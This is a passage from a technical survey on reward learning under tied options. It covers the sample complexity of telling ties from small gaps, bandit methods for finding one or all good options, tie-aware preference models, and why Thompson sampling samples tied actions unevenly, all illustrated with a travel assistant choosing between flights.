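The approximation holds when βΔ is small. Starting from even odds, the assistant needs ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to reach odds of 20 to 1, which is about 95% confidence. With β at 2 and a gap of 1, an answer provides 0.434 nats, so the assistant needs about 7 answers. With a gap of 0.1, an answer provides only 0.005 nats, so it needs about 600. With a gap of 0.01, it needs about 60,000 answers.

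These figures assume that B cannot be better than A, as in the flight example. If either flight could be better, the assistant has to rule out a gap in both directions. This requires the answers to be nearly balanced, and the average for a gap of 0.1 rises to about 990.

A tie is not especially hard to recognise when the only alternative is a large gap. If R2 were true, the assistant would need about 9 answers to reject R1, slightly more than the 7 it needs to reject R2 when R1 is true. Recognising a tie takes many answers when small gaps are also possible.

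However many answers the assistant collects, a small enough gap between two actions would fit them almost as well as a tie. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers*, state the general condition that a learner can finish only if some correct answer remains correct under every small change to the unknown quantities. Otherwise the number of samples needed is infinite, even with only a few possible answers. "A and B are exactly equal" fails this test because the slightest change makes it false. "A and B are within 0.1 of each other" passes if they are tied, but fails if the true gap is exactly 0.1.

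Prior knowledge can make it possible to prove that two actions are exactly tied. If the learner knows that rewards are whole numbers, the smallest nonzero gap is 1, so ruling out gaps of 1 or more proves the tie. The same applies to a grid where every step subtracts one point. The learner must know that the restriction is true, not just assume it. Listing only R1 and R2 as hypotheses also makes the tie provable, but the proof doesn't hold if the true gap could be 0.1.

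### When any one correct answer will do

Most of the theory on how many samples are needed comes from multi-armed bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs and sees a noisy payoff each time. In pure exploration, the learner only has to answer a question about the arms, such as which has the highest average payoff, using as few samples as possible.

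Degenne and Koolen (2019), in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers*, studied questions that can have several correct answers. If μ lists the true averages and δ is the allowed probability of error, then as δ approaches zero any reliable learner needs at least about ln(1/δ) / D(μ) samples on average, where

$$D(\mu) = \max_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \max_{w}\ \inf_{\lambda\,:\, i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_k w_k\, d(\mu_k, \lambda_k)$$

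The learner picks a correct answer i and the fraction w of its samples to take from each arm. The infimum corresponds to the averages λ that would make i wrong and are hardest to distinguish from the true averages μ. The divergence d(μₖ, λₖ) is the evidence that one sample of arm k provides against λ. If the only arm is the question "A or B?", the flights are tied, and the answer is "within ε", then D(μ) is ln cosh(βε/2), the same as before.

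Having several correct answers lets the learner choose the easiest to prove, but it also makes the sampling harder to plan. In one of Degenne and Koolen's examples, the learner has to name an arm with an average below zero, if there is one. Suppose the assistant has to name a flight that lands early on average, and A and B are equally early. It can prove that A is early by collecting arrival times only from A, or do the same for B. If it splits its samples evenly between them, it needs about twice as many arrival times, because only half of them come from each flight.

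The usual method, Track-and-Stop, can split its samples in this way. Garivier and Kaufmann introduced it in 2016 for finding a single best arm. At each step, it estimates the averages, computes the ideal sampling fractions for those estimates, and picks an arm that brings its own fractions closer to the ideal. It also samples every arm occasionally in case an early estimate was wrong. When A and B are tied, tiny fluctuations make first one and then the other look earlier, so the ideal switches between "only A" and "only B". The method ends up with a mixture that is worse than either.

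Degenne and Koolen's remedy, Sticky Track-and-Stop, starts by putting the possible answers in an arbitrary order. It lists the answers that could still be the easiest to prove, picks the first in the order, and keeps working on it until the data rule it out. Degenne and Koolen proved that this reaches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. In a test with ten arms of equal average, where any of ten statements about the averages was an acceptable answer, Sticky Track-and-Stop needed 16,000 samples on average and ordinary Track-and-Stop needed 24,000. They set δ to e⁻⁸⁰ to show the long-run behaviour, so the difference could be larger or smaller at the confidence levels used in practice.

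Identifying the single best arm still takes infinitely many samples when arms A and B are exactly tied for best, because even the smallest increase in B's value would make "A is best" wrong. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, avoids this by assuming that the learner knows how many arms share the top value. If the assistant knows that exactly two flights are tied for best, it can rule out the cases where B alone is best. Truong's version of Track-and-Stop looks for a group of the right size whose lead over every other arm is well supported, then returns one member at random.

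An assistant would rarely know how many flights are tied before learning anything else about them. Symmetry sometimes reveals the number, as when a robot knows that two routes are mirror images. Even then, the method is only guaranteed to find one optimal arm.

Some questions have infinitely many correct answers. For example, if the assistant has to estimate the gap between A and B to within 0.1, any number that close to the truth is correct. Poiani and colleagues show that the sticky method can fail on such questions, because the first answer in the order may keep dropping off the list of candidates as the estimates improve. Always taking the smallest candidate works when the answer is a single number, but when it consists of two or more numbers, a fixed order can make the learner jump between distant answers forever. Their method, Sticky-Sequence Track-and-Stop, only requires the chosen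 answers to converge to a correct one. When only a few answers are equally easy to prove, the learner can ensure this by picking the candidate closest to its previous choice.

### Finding every good option

A learner that must return every optimal action has only one correct answer, the full set of those actions. Degenne and Koolen proved that ordinary Track-and-Stop, with a suitable tracking rule, is optimal in the long run whenever there is only one correct answer. The learner doesn't have to choose between correct answers, but it may need many more samples than it would to find a single optimal action.

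Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, were the first to study this goal. An arm is ε-good if its average is within ε of the highest average, μ₁. For payoffs with bell-curve noise and a standard deviation of 1, they prove that a reliable learner needs on average at least

$$2 \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\ \sum_i \frac{1}{\min\{\,|g_i - \epsilon|,\ g_i + \alpha\,\}^2}$$

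samples, where gᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best. The first distance, |gᵢ − ε|, sets the cost of deciding which side of the threshold, μ₁ − ε, the arm is on. The second, gᵢ + α, sets the cost of locating the threshold, which depends on the best arm and is therefore also unknown. Here α is the margin by which the worst ε-good arm clears the threshold. To be sure that this arm belongs in the set, the learner must check that no arm is more than α better than μ₁, since that would lift the threshold above it.

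For comparison, Mason and colleagues cite a lower bound for finding any one ε-good arm. It is proportional to k/ε² plus the sum of 1/gᵢ² over the other arms, where k is the number of ε-good arms. Suppose the assistant can ask for noisy ratings of the flights. Flights A and B are worth 1, C is worth 0, and ε is 0.1. The table adds a fourth flight, D, and gives the sum in each bound, leaving out the constants and the confidence term.

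| Value of flight D | Find one good flight | Find all good flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 205 | 207 |
| 0.85 | 245 | 601 |
| 0.89 | 284 | 10,201 |
| 0.90 | 301 | infinite |
| 0.91 | 301 | 30,001 |

When D is far from the threshold of 0.9, finding all the good flights takes hardly more evidence than finding one. To name A safely, the assistant already has to show that B is at most 0.1 better, and showing that B is at most 0.1 worse takes similar evidence, so the tie between A and B adds little. The extra evidence is needed mainly for flights near the threshold. If D only just qualifies, the assistant has to measure A and B very precisely as well as D, because A and B determine where the threshold is.

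The gap between finding one optimal action and finding all of them is much larger if the learner already knows one. In the original example, naming one optimal flight takes no questions, while finding out whether B is optimal takes about 7 answers if it is and about 9 if it is not.

Mason and colleagues keep the required number of samples finite by allowing some slack, γ. The learner must return every ε-good arm, may include arms that miss the threshold by up to γ, and must leave out anything worse. Each arm then contributes at most 1/γ² to the sum in the guarantee for their main algorithm. With γ at 0.05, the figure in the last row of the table falls from 30,001 to about 1,200. This slack is reasonable for the travel assistant, since wrongly including a flight worth 0.89 does little harm.

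The algorithm, called (ST)², takes three samples at each step. The first is from the arm that could plausibly be the highest, to locate the threshold. The second is from an arm that seems to be above the threshold but might be below it, and the third is from an arm that seems to be below it but might be above. Mason and colleagues point out that the simpler approach of finding the best arm first and then comparing the rest with it wastes samples when many arms are close to the best. Under an exact tie, the first stage would never end.

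They also argue against asking for a fixed number of top options, using ratings from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. In one week, 27 captions had average ratings within 20% of the best, and in another week, 748 did. A learner told to find the top 50 would have returned many weaker captions in the first week and missed most of the good ones in the second.

These bounds assume that arms are unrelated, whereas a reward learner usually assumes that options share features. In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of known features, so sampling one arm also gives information about others. They prove the first lower bound for this case. Their algorithm, LinFACT, matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor when it chooses samples to measure differences between pairs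 of arms. Their analysis assumes a single best arm, so it covers near-ties at the top but not exact ties.

Shared features can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to check a tie. Suppose A and B differ only by ten minutes of waiting, and the assistant wants to know whether that wait is worth as much as 0.1. If the reward is linear, a hundred-minute difference would be worth ten times as much. The assistant can therefore ask about two flights that differ by a hundred minutes and check for a gap of 1, which takes about 7 answers instead of 600. This method fails if the traveller ignores short waits but minds long ones.

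### From payoffs to people's answers

Much of this theory applies to human comparisons if each question counts as an arm and each answer as a payoff. A Boltzmann answer to "A or B?" is a yes-or-no outcome with a fixed probability. The results of Degenne and Koolen, Truong, and Poiani and colleagues all allow such outcomes. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, but these are enough to determine the optimal set. The answers to different questions are related, because the log-odds for A over C are the sum of those for A over B and B over C. Degenne and Koolen's framework allows known relationships like this. Li and colleagues also extend their analysis to generalised linear models, which include the Boltzmann model for two options with a linear reward. But their learner samples the same options that it has to classify, while a comparison involves two at once.

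Independence is harder to carry over. Each slot machine payout is independent of the last, but a traveller who has just answered "A or B?" will probably give the same answer again, so six hundred repetitions would contain little more information than one. The assistant would have to spread its questions over different pairs with the same features, or over many people with the same tastes.

The learner also needs to know β for the tolerance to have a fixed meaning, because answers depend only on β multiplied by the gap. If the assistant assumes a β of 2 but the traveller's is 0.5, the 600 answers that seem to rule out a gap of 0.1 rule out only a gap of 0.4. Ruling out a gap of 0.1 would take about 9,600 answers.

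The theory also assumes that equally good actions look equally good in the data. Two bandit arms with equal averages produce similar payoffs, but a traveller's habits can make one of two equally good options look better, and asking the same question more times would not reveal the tie.

### Questions that let people report a tie

A person who can answer "about equal" doesn't have to pick one of two tied options out of habit. To learn from this answer, the assistant needs a model of when people give it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two classic models. In both, an option with reward r has strength λ = exp(βr), and a parameter ν controls how common ties are.

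Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that people cannot perceive differences below some threshold:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \nu\lambda_b}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_a\lambda_b}{(\lambda_a+\nu\lambda_b)(\lambda_b+\nu\lambda_a)}$$

The choice model that Bıyık and colleagues use for "about equal" answers has the same form. Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle. It keeps the odds of choosing a over b at λₐ/λ_b, as in the Boltzmann model, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities:

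$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b}}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a\lambda_b}}$$

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that people say two equally good options are equal half the time. The table uses these settings for the question "A or B?", with β set to 2. The last two columns show how many answers it takes to rule out a gap between A and B when they are tied.

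| Answer model | P("equal") under R1 | P("equal") under R2 | Information gain (nats) | Answers to rule out a gap of 1 | Answers to rule out a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | – | – | 0.090 | 7 | 600 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.120 | 6 | 530 |
| Davidson | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.056 | 12 | 1,200 |

Under the Rao–Kupper model, adding the answer "equal" makes a question about a third more informative than a forced choice. Under Davidson's model, it makes the question less informative, because people often answer "equal" even when A is clearly better. Ruling out a small gap still takes many questions under both models. A traveller says "equal" almost as often for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of zero, so the answer shows that the gap is small by the traveller's standards but not that it is zero.

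The right model may also differ between pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that a single tie parameter cannot capture ties across pairs of chatbots, and replaces it with one that varies by pair. A travel assistant that assumed one threshold for all pairs of flights could mistake a user's reluctance to say "equal" for a preference.

Despite these difficulties, "about equal" answers seem useful. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, some of the benefit could have come just from people making fewer mistakes, so the researchers also ran a version in which the learner discarded every such answer. Using the answers improved learning in three of four tasks compared with discarding them, and made little difference in the fourth.

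Chen and colleagues found something similar when training language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Developers often discard pairs whose responses are similar in quality. Adding such pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response marked as better, made the models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO based on the two tie models avoided this loss when trained on the same pairs marked as ties. The ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment does not show how well the tie models describe people who say "equal".

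In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people place a slider anywhere between a strong preference for one option and a strong preference for the other. Without noise, choosing A over B shows only that A is at least as good, while a slider position also shows how large the difference is, relative to the difference at which the person would push the slider all the way. A noiseless answer in the middle means the options are tied, whatever that maximum is.

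Real slider positions are noisy, and Wilde and colleagues model the noise as a bell curve. For their studies with people, they estimated its standard deviation at 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a gap of 1 moved the traveller's slider all the way, the assistant could rule out a gap of 0.1 in about 73 answers instead of 600. The comparison is rough because the noise level was measured, while β was assumed. The number of answers still grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 would take about 7,300.

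Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with three-way choices ("A", "B" or "about equal") in a driving simulator with ten reward features. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the learned feature weights point in the same direction as the true weights. The table shows the average alignment after 20 questions.

| How the learner chose questions | Three-way choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
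| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The slider helped about as much as a better way of choosing questions. The improvement in the car's behaviour was smaller. When questions were chosen by information gain, the car already achieved 97% of the best possible reward with three-way choices, and the slider raised this to 100%. The simulated noise was also only 0.1, much lower than the level estimated for people.

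Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot arm learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink. After ten questions, rewards learned from the slider predicted people's further slider answers significantly better than rewards learned from three-way choices did. But people did not rate the resulting movements significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice easier to use. The researchers measured how well the learner predicted preferences and how good its chosen movement was, but did not measure how many equally good movements it had found.

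## How does belief about the best action behave when two actions are exactly tied?

If two actions are exactly tied, more answers may not settle the learner's belief about which is better. Its estimate of the gap between them shrinks towards zero, but the probability it assigns to the first being better can keep moving between 0 and 1. Some learners use this probability to choose their questions, and they can end up neglecting one of two equally good actions.

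### Why more answers don't help

In the flight example, the assistant has only a few reward hypotheses, and one of them, R1 (1, 1, 0), makes A and B exactly equal. Suppose instead that it starts with a smooth prior, which spreads its belief continuously over every possible gap θ between A and B. Suppose also that the flights are tied, and that the assistant asks "A or B?" n times and gets independent answers.

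According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on the estimated gap. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) explains that this holds under quite mild conditions. The main condition on the prior, as *Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) notes, is that its density is continuous and positive at the true value. The probability that A is better is the area under the curve above zero:

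$$P(\theta > 0 \mid \text{answers}) \approx \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\hat\theta}{s}$$

Here θ̂ is the estimated gap, s measures the noise in a single answer, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the flights are tied and β is 2, s is 1.

The estimated gap and the width of the curve both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their ratio, z, does not shrink. It follows a standard normal distribution however large n is, so Φ(z) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. P-values behave the same way. *P-value* (2018) shows that for one-sided tests the posterior probability and the p-value agree in large samples, and p-values are spread evenly when there is no real difference.

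Suppose the traveller picks A in 55 of 100 answers. The estimated gap is 0.10, z is 1, and the assistant is 84% sure that A is better. If the traveller picks A in 5,050 of 10,000 answers, the estimated gap is only 0.01, but z and the assistant's confidence are the same. After either 100 or 10,000 answers, about one assistant in ten would be at least 95% sure that one of the flights is better.

The belief also keeps changing within a single run, though more and more slowly. The value of z after 100 answers has a correlation of 0.5 with its value after 400 answers and 0.1 with its value after 10,000. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random sums, implies that z will eventually pass any fixed threshold, both positive and negative. An assistant that stops as soon as it is 95% sure will therefore always stop if it can ask for long enough, and the flight it names will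 be a matter of chance.

Since the probability p that A is better is spread evenly, the average entropy of this belief is

$$\int_0^1 \big[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]\,dp = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for a belief about which of two flights is better is 0.69 nats, so on average the answers remove little of that uncertainty, however many answers there are. But the assistant does learn about the size of the gap. After 10,000 answers, its belief about the gap has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it can be practically certain that the flights are within 0.1 of each other.

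### When the hypotheses leave out the tie

The assistant can become far too confident if it considers only a few hypotheses and none makes the two actions equally good. On the return trip, it assumed that one flight was worth 1 and the other 0. If the two are really equal, each answer multiplies the odds by 7.4 in favour of the flight the traveller picked. After 100 answers split 55 to 45, the odds are about 485 million to one in favour of the flight picked more often. The smooth prior gave odds of about five to one for the same answers, because it allowed for small differences in value.

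With more answers, the odds become even more extreme in one direction or the other, so the entropy falls close to zero although the assistant has learned nothing true about which flight is better. Evolutionary biologists have met a similar problem. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes how Bayesian methods can assign increasingly high probability to a wrong evolutionary tree when there is a lot of data and the candidate trees are almost equally correct, or equally incorrect.

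### Giving the tie its own probability

A learner can avoid both problems by treating the exact tie as a separate hypothesis. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, do this for clinical trials, where two treatments may be equally effective. Part of the prior probability goes to a gap of exactly zero, and the rest is spread over a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If that curve is centred on zero, the data multiply the odds in favour of a tie by

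$$\mathrm{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{s^2 + n\tau^2}\right)$$

This quantity is called a Bayes factor. When the flights are tied, z stays moderate, so the square root dominates and belief in the tie grows. When there is a real gap, z² grows in proportion to n, so the exponential dominates and belief in the tie shrinks.

The table shows the odds for a learner that starts at even odds, assuming s and τ are both 1 and the traveller's choices split exactly as expected.

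| Answers | Flights tied | A better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 for a tie | 6 to 1 for a tie |
| 1,000 | 32 to 1 for a tie | 5 to 1 against |
| 2,000 | 45 to 1 for a tie | about 490 to 1 against |
| 10,000 | 100 to 1 for a tie | more than 10¹⁹ to 1 against |

Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) give the general rates in *On Bayes factor functions*. Evidence for a true tie grows only as √n under ordinary priors, while evidence for a real gap typically grows exponentially in n. This is because the alternative to a tie includes gaps too small to detect.

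Datta and colleagues therefore study priors whose density falls to zero at a gap of zero. Under one of these, the normal-moment prior, evidence for a tie grows as n^1.5. With the same scale as before, 100 evenly split answers would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 for a tie instead of 10 to 1. Under other priors of this type, the evidence grows even faster, exponentially in √n. But priors of this type can make small gaps harder to detect. If A is better by 0.1, the normal-moment prior still gives odds of about 20 to 1 for a tie after 1,000 answers, while the ordinary prior already gives odds of 5 to 1 for a gap.

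The width of the prior matters too. If τ were 10 instead of 1, so that the assistant thought much larger gaps were plausible, 100 evenly split answers would favour a tie by 100 to 1. Pawel and Held point out that an infinitely wide prior would make the assistant certain of a tie whatever the data. A designer therefore can't avoid this choice by making the prior as vague as possible.

### Thompson sampling

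So far the assistant has asked the same question regardless of the answers. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, instead uses the current belief to choose what to try next. The learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the best action under that hypothesis, observes the result and updates the posterior. It therefore chooses each action with a probability equal to its current belief that the action is optimal. The method is popular for bandit problems because it keeps regret low.

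Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied Thompson sampling with two identical arms. Each arm pays 1 with the same probability q and 0 otherwise, and the learner starts with a uniform prior on each arm's success rate. They proved that if q is 0, each arm's share of the tries approaches one half, and if q is 1, the first arm's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

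The reason is how the learner reacts to an imbalance. Suppose it has tried the first arm n₁ times and the second n₂ times. The probability that it tries the first arm next is

$$\frac{n_2+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if } q=0, \qquad \frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if } q=1$$

After nine tries of the first arm and one of the second, the learner's probability that the first arm is better is 17% if both arms always fail and 83% if both always succeed. The arm with more tries looks worse after repeated failures, so the learner switches to the other, but it looks more reliably good after repeated successes, so the learner keeps choosing it. When both arms always succeed, one of them ends up with less than 5% of the tries in one run in ten.

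Kalvit and Zeevi call this incomplete learning. In their simulations of 10,000 tries each, the split between the arms quickly went from nearly equal to nearly uniformly distributed across runs as the shared success rate q rose above 0. The shared rate thus affects how evenly the learner samples the arms, although it doesn't affect which arm is better.

Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, worked out the general case for a version of the method that assumes normally distributed noise. The share of tries that each tied arm receives approaches a random limit, whose distribution depends only on how many arms are tied for best. For an arm that is worse than the best by Δ, the number of tries becomes predictable, at about 2σ² ln T / Δ² after T rounds, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the flight example, the learner would reliably work out that C is worse than A and B, but how often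 it tried each of those two would depend on chance.

*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) explains the instability with a formula like the one for Φ(z) above. When two arms are equal, Thompson sampling tries the first with probability Φ of a standardised difference that does not shrink. An arm that looks bad by chance gets fewer tries, so the learner is slow to correct the mistake.

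This also biases the learner's estimates. Han simulated the standardised error in a tied arm's average payoff. For ordinary data, 95% of these errors fall between −1.96 and 1.96, but with two tied arms under Thompson sampling the range was −2.57 to 1.90. Han corrects for this by using the wider, lopsided limits to compute confidence intervals. The right limits depend on the number of tied arms, but they change little between two arms and six. This corrects the intervals' coverage but doesn't make the learner sample the arms more evenly.

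### Rules that split evenly

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules do not have this problem. They try the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\rho \ln t}{N}}$$

where t is the round, N is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, and ρ sets how much the learner explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If the learner neglects one of two equal arms, its bonus becomes larger than the other's until the learner tries it again. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that two tied arms each end up with half the tries. With more arms, each optimal one gets an equal share, provided ρ is large enough and the others are clearly worse.

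The split becomes even because the bonus eventually outweighs chance differences between the averages. Kalvit and Zeevi suggest that this happens so slowly that earlier researchers believed the shares never settled. The rule also treats small gaps much like ties. With ρ at 2 and 10,000 tries, their formula gives the better of two arms about 78% of the tries if the gap is 0.043, and close to half if it is far smaller.

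Kalvit and Zeevi showed that the worst-case regret of the standard UCB rule grows as √(n ln n), which is faster than the best possible rate of √n.

### Repairs to Thompson sampling

Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, keep the random draws but make them more spread out. Ordinary Thompson sampling with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1 draws a value for each arm from a bell curve with variance 1/N around the arm's average. Their version uses variance γ/N, where γ grows slowly with the number of rounds. In the two-arm formula, this divides the standardised difference by √γ:

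$$P(\text{try the first arm}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\right)$$

In the simulations with 10,000 rounds, γ was about 9.7. That value would lower a learner's probability of trying the first arm from 0.84 to 0.63. As γ grows, this probability approaches one half.

They proved that this makes the split even when at most two arms are tied for best. Yan and Zhong extended the result to any number of tied arms and showed that γ can grow arbitrarily slowly. They also proved the same result for a second method, which leaves the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus of √(2b ln T / N) to each draw, where b also grows slowly. Both methods are optimistic because they make rarely tried arms more likely to get a high value.

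Pawel and Held's hypothesis of an exact tie offers a third method. The learner assigns the next patient to the new treatment with probability

$$P(\text{new treatment better}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$$

If the treatments are tied, this probability approaches one half, which has been proved for normally distributed outcomes. After 100 outcomes split evenly between the treatments, with z = s = τ = 1 and a prior probability of one half that the treatments are tied, it is 0.55, compared with 0.84 under ordinary Thompson sampling.

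| Method | Change | What is proven for tied arms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Multiply the variance by γ | Equal shares for up to two | Regret bound up to about γ times higher |
| Yan and Zhong, first method | Multiply the variance by γ, which can grow more slowly | Equal shares for any number | Regret bound up to about γ times higher |
| Yan and Zhong, second method | Add a bonus of strength b | Equal shares for any number | Regret bound up to about b times higher |
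| Pawel and Held | Give the tie its own probability | Equal shares if all the arms are tied | Slower shift to a better arm |

The extra regret comes from trying worse arms more often. Suppose an arm is worse by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, Han's formula gives about 18 tries of that arm under ordinary Thompson sampling, while Yan and Zhong's formula gives about 135 with γ at 9.7.

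Yan and Zhong measured this trade-off in simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best. As γ or b increased, the tied arms received more equal shares and the confidence intervals became more accurate, but regret rose. A setting of (1 + ln ln T)², which is about 10 for 10,000 rounds, brought the coverage of 95% intervals close to 95%. Larger values increased regret with little further benefit.

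With more than two options, the tie hypothesis in Pawel and Held's method is that all of them are equal. Under R1, flights A and B are tied but C is worse, so the evidence eventually rules this hypothesis out and the method goes back to ordinary Thompson sampling. To account for the tie between A and B, the assistant would need a separate hypothesis for each group of flights that might be tied for best.

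### Reward learners that sample from the posterior

A reward learner can use Thompson sampling to choose queries. It draws a reward hypothesis, finds the best action under it, and asks the person to rate that action. This is close to a bandit problem with ratings as payoffs, so the learner can neglect one of two tied flights in the same way. If the assistant collects 1,000 ratings of A and B, and only 50 are of B, its estimate of the gap between them is about as precise as one from 190 ratings split evenly.

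An assistant trying to find every optimal flight may therefore still be unsure whether B is as good as A. It should use a UCB rule or one of the stabilised methods instead, even though it will then ask more questions about C.

Comparisons cause a different problem, because the assistant may keep asking about a tied pair. Suppose it draws two hypotheses and, if they disagree about which flight is best, asks the traveller to compare the two flights, A and B. Each answer provides evidence about both flights, so neither is neglected. If the assistant believes that A is better with probability p, its two draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With a smooth prior, this probability averages one third across runs after any fixed large number of answers if the flights are tied, but falls towards zero if one is truly better.

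Most of the later questions will therefore be about ties. This does less harm than always asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict, because the assistant still asks about other trips whenever its draws differ on them. For example, when it is 88% sure which return flight is better, its draws differ 21% of the time.

An assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain about which flight is better gives the tied pair less and less priority. With β = 2 and the assistant at even odds after n answers, one more answer is expected to provide about 0.32/n nats. That is about 0.003 nats after 100 answers and 0.00003 after 10,000, even though the assistant is as unsure which flight is better as it was at the start.

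*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2018) modifies Thompson sampling for problems where the goal is to identify the best option and trying worse ones along the way is acceptable. Ordinary Thompson sampling is slow at this because once it is 95% confident in one option, it tries the others only about once in 20 rounds. In a test with five options, it needed over 250% more measurements than Russo's version to reach 99% confidence.

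Russo's version, top-two Thompson sampling, draws a best option and then flips a coin. On heads it measures that option, and on tails it keeps drawing until a different option comes out best, and measures that one. If only A and B are left and the coin is fair, the learner measures each half the time whatever it believes, so it can't neglect either. Russo proved that belief in the best option approaches certainty exponentially fast, assuming no two options are equal. With a smooth prior and an exact tie, the belief about which flight is better keeps fluctuating despite the even split.

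Most of these theorems concern separate arms with payoffs that the learner observes directly. In a reward model with shared features, a rating of A can also provide information about B, which should limit the damage from neglecting B. The damage could be worse in longer tasks, because a learner that neglects one of two equally good routes also misses what it could have learned in every state along that route. Guo and colleagues extend Thompson sampling to longer tasks by drawing a whole set of optimal action values, Q*, and acting on it.

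## How can uncertainty about the reward grow as answers arrive?

An answer makes a learner less certain about the reward when it contradicts something the learner strongly believed. By the learner's own calculation, answers cannot increase its uncertainty on average. But that calculation relies on its model of the person and its list of reward hypotheses, and if either is wrong, uncertainty can rise on average or never settle. This differs from an exact tie, where belief about which action is better keeps shifting even under a correct model, and from ambiguity that no data can remove, where uncertainty stops falling but does not grow.

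### One surprising answer

Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.9 to R2 (1, 0, 0) and 0.1 to R1 (1, 1, 0), so the entropy of its belief is 0.33 nats. β is 2, and the assistant asks "A or B?".

| Answer | Predicted probability | Belief in R2 afterwards | Entropy afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.29 |

If the traveller picks B, the assistant's entropy nearly doubles. The average still falls, because B is unlikely. This is true of every question, since the expected fall in entropy equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence from one distribution to another is

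$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

D(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The expected information gain is the average of D(posterior ‖ prior) over the possible answers, so it can't be negative. The prior here is the belief just before the question. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

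*Observed* information, the change after one particular answer, can be negative. *Changes in Utility as Information* defines it as the change in expected utility, and discusses whether a decision maker should regret or discard an observation that lowers expected utility. Discarding such answers would be a serious mistake for the travel assistant. If R1 were true and the assistant ignored every answer that raised its entropy, it would ignore every B. After five answers of A, it would favour R2 by about 150 to 1, however many times the traveller had also picked B.

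The average in the table also depends on whose probabilities for the answers are used. If R1 is true, the traveller picks B half the time, and the average entropy after one answer is 0.43 nats, higher than before. The assistant is still making progress, because its average probability for R1 rises from 0.10 to 0.19. A learner that starts out confident and wrong has to become less certain before it can become confident in the truth. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the model of the answers is correct, the log of the probability given to the truth never falls on average, whatever the truth is.

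Variance can rise in the same way. Cook, in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, works through the case of an unknown success rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and variance

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

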